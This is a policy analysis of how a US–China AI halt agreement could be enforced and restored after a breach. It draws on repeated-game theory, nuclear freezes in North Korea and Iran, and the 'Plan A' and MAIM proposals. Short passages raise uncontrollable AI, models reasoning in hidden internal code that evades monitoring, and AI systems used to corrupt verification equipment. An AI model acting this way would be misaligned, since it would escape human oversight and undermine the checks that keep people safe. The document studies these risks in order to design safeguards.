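No court can compel the United States or China to keep a halt agreement, so each keeps it largely because of what it expects to happen after a breach. Game theorists study such agreements with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice year after year. The simplest threat, known as the grim trigger, is that nobody will ever cooperate again after a single breach.

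Suppose a government values a year of the halt at 60, a year of open racing at 20, and a year in which it races while its rival holds back at 100. If it breaks out, it gains 40 in the first year, then loses 40 in each year of racing that follows. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to next year relative to this one, so *δ* is 0.9 if next year counts for 90 percent as much. If the states renew the agreement after *T* years of racing, the threat of that racing deters a breakout only if *δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*^*T* is at least 1.

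| How long the race lasts | Lowest *δ* at which the threat works |
|---|---|
| For ever | 0.50 |
| Three years | 0.54 |
| Two years | 0.62 |
| One year | The threat never works |

Even a fairly short-sighted government keeps the agreement if the race that follows a breakout would last forever. But if it expects everyone to be negotiating again within a year, the threat of a race deters it only if it cares about next year as much as this one.

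Expecting renewal is reasonable, because once the race has begun both states would be better off ending it. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation they would all gladly exchange for another that the same plan allows. The grim trigger fails this test. In the example, both states lose 40 a year by carrying out the punishment, which they could recover by agreeing to forget the breach. A government that foresees this has less to fear from breaking out. The expectation of renewal would also have some precedent, since governments have gone back to sealing nuclear equipment after earlier deals broke down, as in North Korea and Iran.

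The remedy is a punishment that the injured player prefers to forgiveness. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the offender can cooperate for a while as the injured player defects, before both cooperate again. The injured player then has no reason to end the punishment early, and the offender accepts it because it restores cooperation.

A renewed halt agreement could similarly punish a breach without resorting to a permanent race. If A had broken out, it might have to keep all its chips sealed for two years while B ran some of its own for ordinary commercial services, or destroy a larger share of its stock than B. But A would have to accept the penalty at a time when it might have the best model in the world.

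The theory is also limited because it assumes that the game stays the same. By the second round, stored chips allow a breakout in under six weeks, and the gain from moving first may be larger. If that gain rose from 40 to 60, the threat of a permanent race would work only if *δ* were at least 0.60, and the threat of a two-year race only if *δ* were at least 0.82. A race might also produce an AI that nobody could control, in which case there would be no next round. A government that took this risk seriously would be reluctant to break out, but it would also be eager to end any race quickly, which would make its threat to race permanently harder to believe.

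### Tolerating some violations

Ending the agreement permanently is also a dangerous response to mistakes. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a false alarm will end the agreement for good, the agreement has a 40 percent chance of ending within ten years. A temporary punishment lets the members recover from errors.

George Downs and David Rocke gave a different reason for leniency in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), a study of trade agreements. Leaders don't know in advance how strongly interest groups at home will press them to break the rules. If the penalty is too light, leaders will give in all the time. If it is so harsh that a breach is never worthwhile, the agreement may become intolerable to a leader under exceptional pressure, or governments may refuse to sign at all. Downs and Rocke concluded that states can do better with a penalty that deters most violations but lets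 a leader in real difficulty break the rules, accept the penalty and return to compliance.

This works for tariffs because a government can remove them. It would also work for minor breaches of a halt agreement, such as declaring a cluster late or running a slightly oversized training job. It works badly for a restart because the state that broke out keeps what it learned, which makes the next breakout faster. Members could tolerate breaches up to a small share of the danger level, but they would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. In the illustration, 300,000 chip-months is 1 percent of the danger level in the first round and 8 percent in the second.

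### Destroying chips a second time

Suppose A and B destroyed their chips under the first agreement, and A then used hidden ones to get ahead. To rebuild the agreement, B would have to trust the same arrangement again. It would also have to destroy the 3 million chips it had made during the race, worth about $93 billion at 2025 prices, after already writing off more than $300 billion. Its leaders would have trouble explaining to voters or party rivals why they should do this twice.

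B would probably want to store its own chips and have A destroy A's. If A refused, the obvious compromise would be for both to store their chips, but this would lose most of what the first round of destruction had achieved. If each had 3 million chips in storage, a state could reach the second danger level in about two and a quarter months. That is only a month later than if both had stored everything from the beginning, and almost eight months sooner than if they destroyed the new chips as well.

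B's experience could also make it more willing to destroy its chips again. Because of the first destruction, a year of racing ended before anyone had a dangerous model, and a government that had watched A's factories slowly restart might value the time this gave it. B's choice would depend largely on how A had cheated. If A had only reopened its factories, B would have been just a month behind, and might ask for tighter control of the factories and agree to destroy its chips again. If A had relied on hidden chips, B would have good reason to keep a stock of its own.

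The two states could reduce the risk by destroying their chips in stages. Each might crush 300,000 at a time and continue only after inspectors had confirmed that the other had done the same. If A stopped halfway, B would have lost at most one batch more than A. Stages don't protect B against chips that A never declared. The last batches are the most dangerous for B to give up, because by then A's hidden chips could outnumber B's remaining chips.

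## Sealed and destroyed equipment in North Korea and Iran

No country has yet stored or destroyed AI chips under an agreement, but two have stored and destroyed nuclear equipment under one. North Korea shut its Yongbyon nuclear site in 1994 and again in 2007, and restarted it both times. Under a nuclear deal, Iran finished putting about 13,000 centrifuges into storage and filled a reactor's core with concrete in early 2016, then began to break the deal in 2019. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the equipment in both countries, and their records show much of what came back into use and how quickly.

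### The freeze of 1994

Yongbyon made plutonium for nuclear weapons in three steps. One plant made uranium fuel rods, a small reactor turned some of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolved the used rods to extract the plutonium. The reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. North Korea was also building two much larger reactors. An American negotiator estimated that these could have yielded 200 kilograms a year, enough for nearly 30 bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

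In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze all five facilities in return for two modern power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout the freeze, but North Korea refused to let them take samples, according to the agency's history of its work there, *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011). The inspectors could therefore confirm that the declared plants were idle, but could not determine how much plutonium the country had already made.

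The most dangerous items on the site were 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for four or five weapons. American and North Korean technicians sealed them in 400 steel canisters at the bottom of a pool. They began preparing in 1995 and finished in June 2000.

### Broken seals in December 2002

In October 2002, the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make material for bombs. The oil deliveries stopped that December, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. On December 12, North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze.

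The next steps took less than three weeks. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on December 21 and those at the fuel pool the next day. By December 24 they had also removed seals at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. The last inspectors left on December 31.

North Korean officials later told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that reprocessing had begun in mid-January 2003 and the reactor had restarted in February. The sealed reprocessing plant was therefore back in use within about five weeks, and the reactor within about two months. The officials said they had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods by the end of June. Hecker reported their account to the US Senate in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research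 Center in North Korea* (2004).

Hecker could confirm only part of this. The reactor was running in January 2004, the rods were gone from the pool, and a closed canister he picked at random was empty. But nothing on the tour proved that the reprocessing plant had operated when the officials said it had.

The freeze did its most lasting damage to plants that were left to decay without being dismantled. Officials said that the smaller of the two unfinished reactors had been within a year of completion in 1994. Ten years later, Hecker saw cracked concrete and heavily corroded steel, and by 2008 he had concluded that neither of the large reactors was salvageable. One building at the fuel plant had decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned it. Eight years of neglect had eliminated a potential 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The small reactor had been carefully sealed, which delayed its restart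 by only two months.

Chips have no moving parts and should deteriorate less in storage than a half-built reactor. The servers and power systems around them are less durable, so an agreement that barred owners from servicing this equipment in storage would slow a restart a little more each year.

### Disablement and the cooling tower

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Four months later it agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to shut Yongbyon again. An IAEA team arrived on July 14, 2007, and confirmed the shutdown three days later.

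The second freeze did not restore the situation of 1994. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) notes that North Korea had improved the reprocessing plant since 2002, adding equipment to turn the plant's product into plutonium metal. Inspectors still had no access to the plutonium. North Korea said it had 30 kilograms, while Hecker estimated 40 to 50.

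This time the parties went beyond seals and agreed on "disablement", making the plants harder but not impossible to restart. *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists 12 disablement steps. Workers took furnaces and lathes out of the fuel plant, cut the reactor's outer cooling pipes, removed the wooden interior of its cooling tower, and took away the machinery that fed used rods into the reprocessing plant. They also began unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods.

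North Korea kept all the removed equipment in storage. Hecker thought its leaders meant to give up making plutonium if the other governments kept their promises, but had kept the means to restart in case those governments did not. He estimated that restarting everything would take six to 12 months, or 12 to 18 if North Korea finished unloading the reactor and gave up its fresh fuel. North Korea refused to give up the fresh fuel, and it slowed the unloading from 80 rods a day to 30 while it waited for the other governments to deliver what they had promised.

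In June 2008, North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon on television. The tower was the only large structure at the site that it destroyed under either agreement. The demolition also made it harder to tell from satellite images when the reactor was running, because steam from the tower had been among the easiest signs to spot.

### The second collapse

North Korea began reversing the disablement within three months, during a dispute with Washington over inspections and its place on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. It returned some of the removed equipment to the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Non-proliferation dominates as IAEA looks to the future*. Inspectors removed their seals from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request by September 24, and North Korea told them it would introduce nuclear material a week later, according to the IAEA (2008). Hecker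 thought the plant, which had been disabled less than the others, could be running about a month after its machinery was back in place, as Arms Control Today's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* reported.

The facility did not run that autumn. In October the United States took North Korea off the terrorism list, and North Korea resumed the disablement. It had used a partial restart to win a concession, which took little effort because it still had the equipment and could reinstall it. A government with sealed chips could do the same by unpacking a few of them.

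In April 2009, the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and on April 14 North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA. The inspectors left two days later. On April 25, 11 days after ending cooperation, North Korea announced that it was reprocessing fuel again, and it reported finishing by the end of August. Its work the previous September may have saved it some time.

North Korea left its Yongbyon reactor off and built a uranium enrichment plant. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* reports that officials showed Hecker the modern plant in November 2010. It had 2,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The officials said construction had begun in April 2009, which would mean it took at most 19 months. The centrifuges stood inside the fuel plant that workers had partly disabled in 2007.

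This speed suggests that much of the work had started earlier and elsewhere. The IAEA found that North Korea had obtained some enrichment technology from a clandestine supply network, and in 2002 the United States had accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korean officials told Hecker in February 2008, while disablement was well under way, that no such programme existed. The seals and explosives had not affected the enrichment work.

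### Restarting without the tower

On April 2, 2013, North Korea said it would restart the reactor. Satellite images from August 31 showed steam rising from the turbine building, according to *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) from 38 North, a website that analyses events in North Korea. The restart had therefore taken five months from the announcement. It may have taken slightly longer, because the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2013) dates some of the construction next to the reactor to the period from March to June.

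North Korea never rebuilt the cooling tower. The reactor's chief engineer had said in 2008 that replacing just the tower's interior would take a year. Workers instead connected the reactor's cooling pipes to a new pump-house that drew river water for another reactor under construction nearby. North Korea had already used a riverside pump-house in the copy of the Yongbyon reactor that it built in Syria.

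Because of this shortcut, the reactor needed more river water, as 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014) explains. By that summer, workers had dug large amounts of sand from the riverbed to repair a dam, and the reactor appeared to have stopped for a time, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014).

North Korea restarted the reactor more than five years after demolishing the tower, but losing the tower probably caused little of that delay. North Korea had a second source of bomb material to develop, and once it decided to run the reactor, it needed only months to restart it.

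Enrichment has since become the main area of growth. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes a new building with room for up to 28 linked groups of centrifuges. The plant that Hecker saw in 2010 had six. If the groups are the same size, the new building could hold more than 9,000 machines. North Korea has also been enlarging the older plant. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the exterior of an extension was finished by late October 2026. The IAEA monitors the work by satellite because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

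### Iran's stored centrifuges and concrete-filled core

In July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The other governments lifted many of their sanctions in return. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed at its Natanz and Fordow sites. About 18,000 were IR-1s, an old and unreliable design, and 1,008 were IR-2ms, which enrich uranium several times faster.

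The deal let Iran leave 6,104 IR-1s in place and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. By January 2016 Iran had moved its other roughly 13,000 centrifuges, including the IR-2ms, into a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could remove a stored IR-1 only as a replacement for one that had failed. Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that these measures lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

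The parties imposed stricter measures on the unfinished reactor at Arak. As originally designed, it could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran took out the core vessel, which would have held the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete while inspectors watched. The deal provided for a redesigned reactor that would make much less plutonium.

Even this may not have been final. In 2019, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes to replace those it filled with concrete. If so, the inspectors had certified the destruction of one set of tubes without knowing about another. Hidden chips would create the same problem.

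### What Iran brought back

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to break them in steps about two months apart. It said it would reverse each step if the other governments restored the economic benefits it had lost.

The fastest return came from machines that had never gone into storage. Fordow still had 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in place, which the deal had barred from enriching uranium. On November 5, 2019, Iran's president announced that Iran would no longer observe this ban, and by November 9 the centrifuges were enriching.

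The stored IR-2ms took longer to bring back. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the installation of at least 1,000 IR-2ms within three months. By late April 2021, the IAEA had counted up to 1,044 in the underground hall at Natanz, though not all were running yet. That is close to the 1,008 in storage, so Iran probably drew heavily on the store. If so, it took up to five months to bring the machines back, even though they had been stored at Natanz.

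Most of the stored IR-1s seem never to have returned to regular use. Iran used some to replace broken machines, but it made new centrifuges rather than rebuild its earlier total. It used two newer designs, the IR-4 and the IR-6, when it first enriched uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. (Bombs usually need about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60.) In the summer of 2024, it installed almost 1,400 IR-6s at Fordow in about two months. If an IR-6 does the work of about six IR-1s, as outside estimates suggest, 2,000 IR-6s could replace 12,000 stored IR-1s.

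The uranium that Iran had shipped abroad took much longer to replace. Iran exceeded the deal's limit on its stock in July 2019 and had a little over 9 tonnes by May 2025, still less than it had sent to Russia. But the part that mattered most for a bomb was the more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a level Iran had never reached before the deal.

Iran also limited inspectors' access in February 2021 and removed many of their cameras in June 2022. The IAEA later said it could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had made. By then, inspectors knew most about the centrifuges in monitored storage, which were the ones Iran needed least.

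Work at Arak went far more slowly. Iran planned to start the redesigned reactor in 2026, but Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran had filled the old core with concrete.

### The strikes and the return of sanctions

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged every known Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that Iran had just declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The targets included Natanz, where Iran had kept its stored centrifuges.

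Under a clause in the 2015 deal designed to get around vetoes, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The clause worked as intended, but the three governments used it six years after Iran's first breach and less than two months before it expired. NATO had been similarly slow to respond to Russia's suspension of the conventional forces treaty.

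By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on February 28, 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November 2026, Iran said that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States and its European partners accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

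The IAEA doesn't know exactly where Iran's underground enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Bombing probably destroyed more equipment than Iran would have given up under any agreement, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many centrifuges survive or how quickly Iran could use them. By contrast, when Iran filled the Arak reactor core with concrete, inspectors could certify the result.

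### How much time destruction bought

The table compares the two countries' restarts. Several of the North Korean dates are based on official statements that inspectors could not check.

| Equipment | Treatment | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow centrifuges, 2019 | Left in place but idle or barred from uranium | 4 days |
| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, 2009 | Partly disabled and sealed | 11 days |
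| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, 2002 | Sealed | About 5 weeks |
| Yongbyon reactor, 2002 | Sealed | About 2 months |
| About 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, 2020 | Removed and stored | Under 5 months, not all running |
| Yongbyon reactor, 2013 | Disabled, cooling tower destroyed | About 5 months |
| Arak reactor | Core filled with concrete | Not running after 9 years |
| North Korea's two larger reactors | Frozen without maintenance | Never finished |

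The Yongbyon reactor provides the closest to a fair comparison because North Korea restarted the same reactor twice. The second restart took about three months longer, but this difference overstates the effect of destroying the tower because workers also had to restore other parts of the reactor after six idle years.

Destruction seems to have worked far better at Arak, though the concrete was only one of several obstacles. Iran had also accepted a new reactor design, needed foreign help to build it, and already had a quicker route to bomb material through enrichment. If Salehi was telling the truth about the spare tubes, Iran might have been able to rebuild the old core years earlier but chose not to.

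The destroyed cooling tower was also easier to do without than the destroyed core vessel, because a river can carry away a reactor's heat, while the core vessel is a specialised part with no ready substitute. For AI, the buildings and cooling systems of a data centre resemble the tower, and the chips are closer to the core vessel. An agreement that required data centres to be demolished but left the chips in a warehouse might therefore delay a restart only by the months it takes to improvise new sites. Destroying the chips would delay it longer, at least in a state that could not make or buy others.

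Distance also seems to affect how quickly equipment can be restarted. Iranian centrifuges that stayed connected to pipes and power were running again in days, while those in a nearby hall took months. This supports the earlier suggestion of storing chips outside their servers and far from power supplies. The comparison isn't exact, since Iran was also carrying out other work at Natanz, and an explosion there in April 2021 cut the power.

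### New technology and political decisions

In both countries, new equipment eventually mattered more than what happened to the old equipment. North Korea added a route to the bomb that did not need the reactor, and Iran's newer centrifuges left it with little use for most of its stored ones. Destroying the 12,000 stored IR-1s in 2016 would have changed Iran's later progress only slightly. Losing the IR-2ms would probably have set Iran back more, because it needed about 1,000 good centrifuges quickly in 2021 and had them ready.

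A stock of sealed chips would probably become less important in the same way if factories kept making better ones. It would matter most in the first few years of an agreement, or for longer if the agreement also stopped new designs and limited production. But better algorithms can make an old chip more useful, whereas a stored IR-1 never improved.

Politics accounts for much of the rest. Iran needed four days to restart Fordow but waited 18 months after the American withdrawal before doing so. North Korea left its reactor idle for four years after it expelled the inspectors. Both governments could have moved sooner and decided not to, so the time between an agreement's collapse and a restart is a poor measure of how soon each could have resumed after storage or destruction. The time from the decision to restart until the equipment is in use is a better measure, though it is uncertain where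 preparations began in secret.

### Sealing and renewal

Sealing made the second North Korean freeze easy to carry out. The same plants were still there, the IAEA knew them, and it confirmed in three days that they had shut down. North Korea was willing to disable equipment that it could keep, but it resisted giving up its fresh fuel permanently. A demand in 2007 that it destroy everything might have prevented an agreement.

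But by 2007 North Korea had also extracted enough plutonium for several bombs and tested one, so its ageing reactor was worth less to it than before. It may have agreed to the freeze mainly for that reason.

The next attempt covered the new enrichment plant. In March 2012, North Korea invited the IAEA to discuss monitoring a pause in enrichment at Yongbyon, but by June the invitation no longer stood, according to the IAEA. In 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for sanctions relief. President Trump refused, partly because American intelligence knew of enrichment elsewhere. With each collapse, North Korea had more facilities that the old terms didn't cover, so sealing the familiar ones restricted less of its program.

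Storage became a point of dispute when negotiators tried to restore the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that a future American president would not abandon the deal again, which President Biden could not give. As a substitute, Iranian negotiators reportedly wanted to keep their advanced centrifuges in sealed storage inside the country, while Western governments would have preferred them destroyed or sent abroad. The talks failed, and disagreements over sanctions and an IAEA investigation contributed at least as much as the dispute over centrifuges.

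After a first breakout, the United States and China could disagree in the same way over whether to store or destroy their chips.

### Only one side had equipment to restart

Two cases are too few to show how often breakout or restart happens, and neither resembles a halt agreement between equals. North Korea and Iran accepted limits on their own equipment, while the United States promised fuel, reactors or relief from sanctions. When these deals failed, the United States could stop the fuel shipments or restore the sanctions, but it had no sealed plants of its own to reopen. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it did not need to build them before either country did.

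The restarts therefore show how long one government needed to bring equipment back, usually under sanctions and with limited industry, but not whether a rival with its own sealed stock would have held back or rushed to use it. The United States and China could probably reinstall chips faster than North Korea rerouted its cooling pipes, and each would be watching the other's reinstallation.

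## Agreeing in advance which chips survive a collapse

When North Korea and Iran signed their nuclear agreements, nobody settled what equipment each side could return to if the agreement failed. Members of a halt agreement could settle this at the start by listing which chips everyone keeps after a collapse and which they will destroy. The most developed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026. Larsen, who co-wrote it, writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth.

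### Storage and destruction in one plan

Plan A is a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, who separately proposed that each side destroy a fraction of its chips. They present the story as a recommendation, but they give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

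AI keeps advancing under this deal. The members ban intelligence explosions, publish their research and let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. Throughout this time companies keep making chips and building data centres, so the members hold far more computing power each year than they did when they signed.

The plan deals with this growth by treating old and new computing power differently. Each side keeps a reserve, called cold storage, that the other side can't reach. The members agree the sizes of these reserves in advance, in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. All computing power they build after signing goes where the rival can destroy it. New American data centres go in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones go in Canada, next to the United States. The chips in them stop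 working unless they receive regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. The plan's term for this arrangement is mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because a government might worry that the other side could hack the electronic one. The locations are meant to allow the chips to be destroyed with almost no casualties. Kokotajlo argues that a Chinese missile attack on data centres in northern Virginia could easily start a world war. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, says that if the sites were much further from the rival's territory, the two sides might fight over them, the owner might successfully defend them, or neither side might consider an attack worthwhile.

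Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to the plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that it treats them as convenient locations rather than as sovereign countries. Kokotajlo answers that if they refused, other countries would volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might want a share of the data centres or the right to see what they were doing.

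### How a collapse would run

Kokotajlo describes several ways the deal could fail. One government might start an intelligence explosion and ignore every threat and plea to stop. The governments might stop being open with each other, so neither could tell what the other's data centres were doing. Or they might go to war over something else, such as Taiwan.

Suppose the United States stops publishing its research logs in 2035, during a crisis over Taiwan. China demands access to the American data centres and doesn't get it. China then stops sending continue messages, and the American chips in Mongolia shut down. The United States does the same to the Chinese chips in Canada. The two governments may still be able to go back. If the chips start working again when the messages resume, the shutdown has in effect stored them.

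China then suspects that American engineers have found a way around the lock, and sends troops into Mongolia. The American staff can't defend the site, so they destroy the chips to keep China from capturing them. The Chinese staff in Canada do the same when American troops approach. Each government now has only the chips in its cold storage, and any race starts with those.

Kokotajlo sees this as a last resort with very serious drawbacks, but the authors think a breakdown is quite likely. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Friedman gives the figure as roughly 48 percent.

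A 50 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year if the risk is constant. If the members restored the deal promptly after each failure and the risk stayed the same, they would have about a 40 percent chance of at least two failures within 20 years. This is an illustration, since the estimate also includes deals that decay without collapsing, and a second deal might be weaker or stronger than the first.

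It is also unclear who would decide that the deal had failed. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for giving a lot of detail about the stalemate between the two countries but almost none about how they would make decisions. In the example, China might regard the missing logs as a violation while the United States called them a wartime precaution. Destroying chips because of a false alarm would be permanent, unlike mistakenly restarting them from storage.

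### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat to destroy a rival's AI hardware is older than Plan A. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if any state aggressively tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. This could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They compare MAIM to Cold War mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power held back because the other could retaliate.

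MAIM doesn't require an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to sabotage. They propose measures to keep the threat stable, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi describes Plan A as a version of MAIM, but it differs in two ways that matter after a collapse. First, both sides know beforehand how much the other will have left, because they have agreed on the cold storage. Nobody knows this under MAIM, where a government attacks whatever it can reach. Second, Plan A aims to remove most of the computing power on both sides, rather than stop one state's project, so that a new race would be no faster than the one they had avoided.

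### Why the authors would build more chips

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favors continuing to make chips so that the delay produces better safety research, although stopping production would be simpler and would leave no new chips to destroy. It argues that learning to control superintelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed. Large numbers of capable, well-controlled AI systems could do that work much sooner, but they need chips to run on.

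More computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Many current models reason in written steps that people can read. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might be more capable with the same computing power, but it would be harder to monitor. With spare chips, the members could ban models that reason in internal code and use more computing power to make models with readable reasoning equally capable.

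The authors would also rather make progress through chips than through better algorithms, because secret projects can use published algorithms but not the chips in a guarded data centre.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if it relies on a simple cap on computing power for ten years, and 20 percent if it does not slow down at all. These are one person's guesses, and the project itself thinks the world may not carry out the plan well for that long. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and cites about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

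### The dry tinder criticism

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, compares the new chips to dry tinder. In its analogy, a city stops a fire at its gates and then builds large wooden structures to study it, so the fire will spread much faster than before if it gets in.

In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 through 2033, then about 60 percent a year until 2040. The table combines this growth with the authors' estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

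| If the deal fails in | Computing power | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 14 hours |

Kokotajlo gives a milder example, in which superintelligence is a year away in 2029 and perhaps a month away in 2033. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so both versions are extrapolated from a guess. But the plan's proponents accept the basic point and proposed mutual destruction largely because of it.

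Algorithms add to the danger from computing power. Under the plan, companies publish new algorithms, and the members decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones almost at once. The number of possible violators would also rise through the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquired enough chips for a fast explosion. Each might be tempted to move first for fear that another would.

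How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the extra chips. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But a shortage of computing power might have prevented an explosion and kept the risk of extinction nearer 10 percent, in which case the extra chips could cause the disaster the deal was meant to prevent.

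### Doubts about the threat

The members can burn the tinder only if they notice a violation, reach the chips and decide to destroy them. Forethought doubts all three.

Kokotajlo expects fast detection, because data centres would publish logs of their research as it happened and rival companies and governments would read them. Monthly inspections would be worse, since a developer could start a forbidden project as soon as the inspectors left. But a government planning to break the deal might first corrupt the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. Forethought suggests limiting how much AI systems everywhere can help with this. If detection took two days, an explosion in 2033 would still have nearly two weeks to run, but one in 2040 would already have finished.

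Destroying chips also takes time. In that time, a prepared government could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, jam its rival's forces and fly in troops to hold the data centres. It might also copy its best model and algorithms to another site before the attack. One remedy is to keep each country's forces well away from its own data centres.

Choosing where to put data centres would be harder with more countries involved. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's computing power and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe broke the deal together, the United States could not stop them.

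Forethought is most worried that the injured side would choose not to attack, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would instead deter a government from punishing a violation. The losses would also grow over time, because by the late 2030s the factories and robots that each side would have to destroy would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying them.

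The continue messages partly resolve this doubt. A government too hesitant to launch missiles might also fail to send a message, and the rival's chips would then stop by default. This helps only if the messages lapse automatically. If officials can keep sending them, a government afraid of retaliation would probably do so.

Friedman, by contrast, worries that governments might destroy chips too readily. A nuclear power can withstand a first strike because some of its missiles will survive. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada could not survive one, so in a crisis each government would have a reason to use its own before losing them, or to seize the other side's first.

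### Limiting hardware first

Forethought suggests reversing the plan, so that the members ban new chips and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. The world's stock of chips would stay near its level at signing, so the members would not need foreign data centres or a threat to destroy them. If the deal failed, a race would start with better algorithms but without a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power.

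This has two main drawbacks. Developers with few chips would need efficient, hard-to-monitor designs sooner, and secret projects could use the software. The members could reduce that leakage by favouring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, or that run badly on any hardware but their own.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could begin building chips again if they found the new designs too dangerous, whereas if they had built up hardware for five years and then lost confidence in the monitoring, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that their economies depended on.

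In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, another reader favoured a similar approach and thought heavy restrictions on chips might gain 15 to 30 years without a ban on research. One of the plan's authors objected to such approaches in general, arguing that a very slow race after a collapse is of limited value if the members have made little use of AI in the meantime, because they will have learned less about controlling it.

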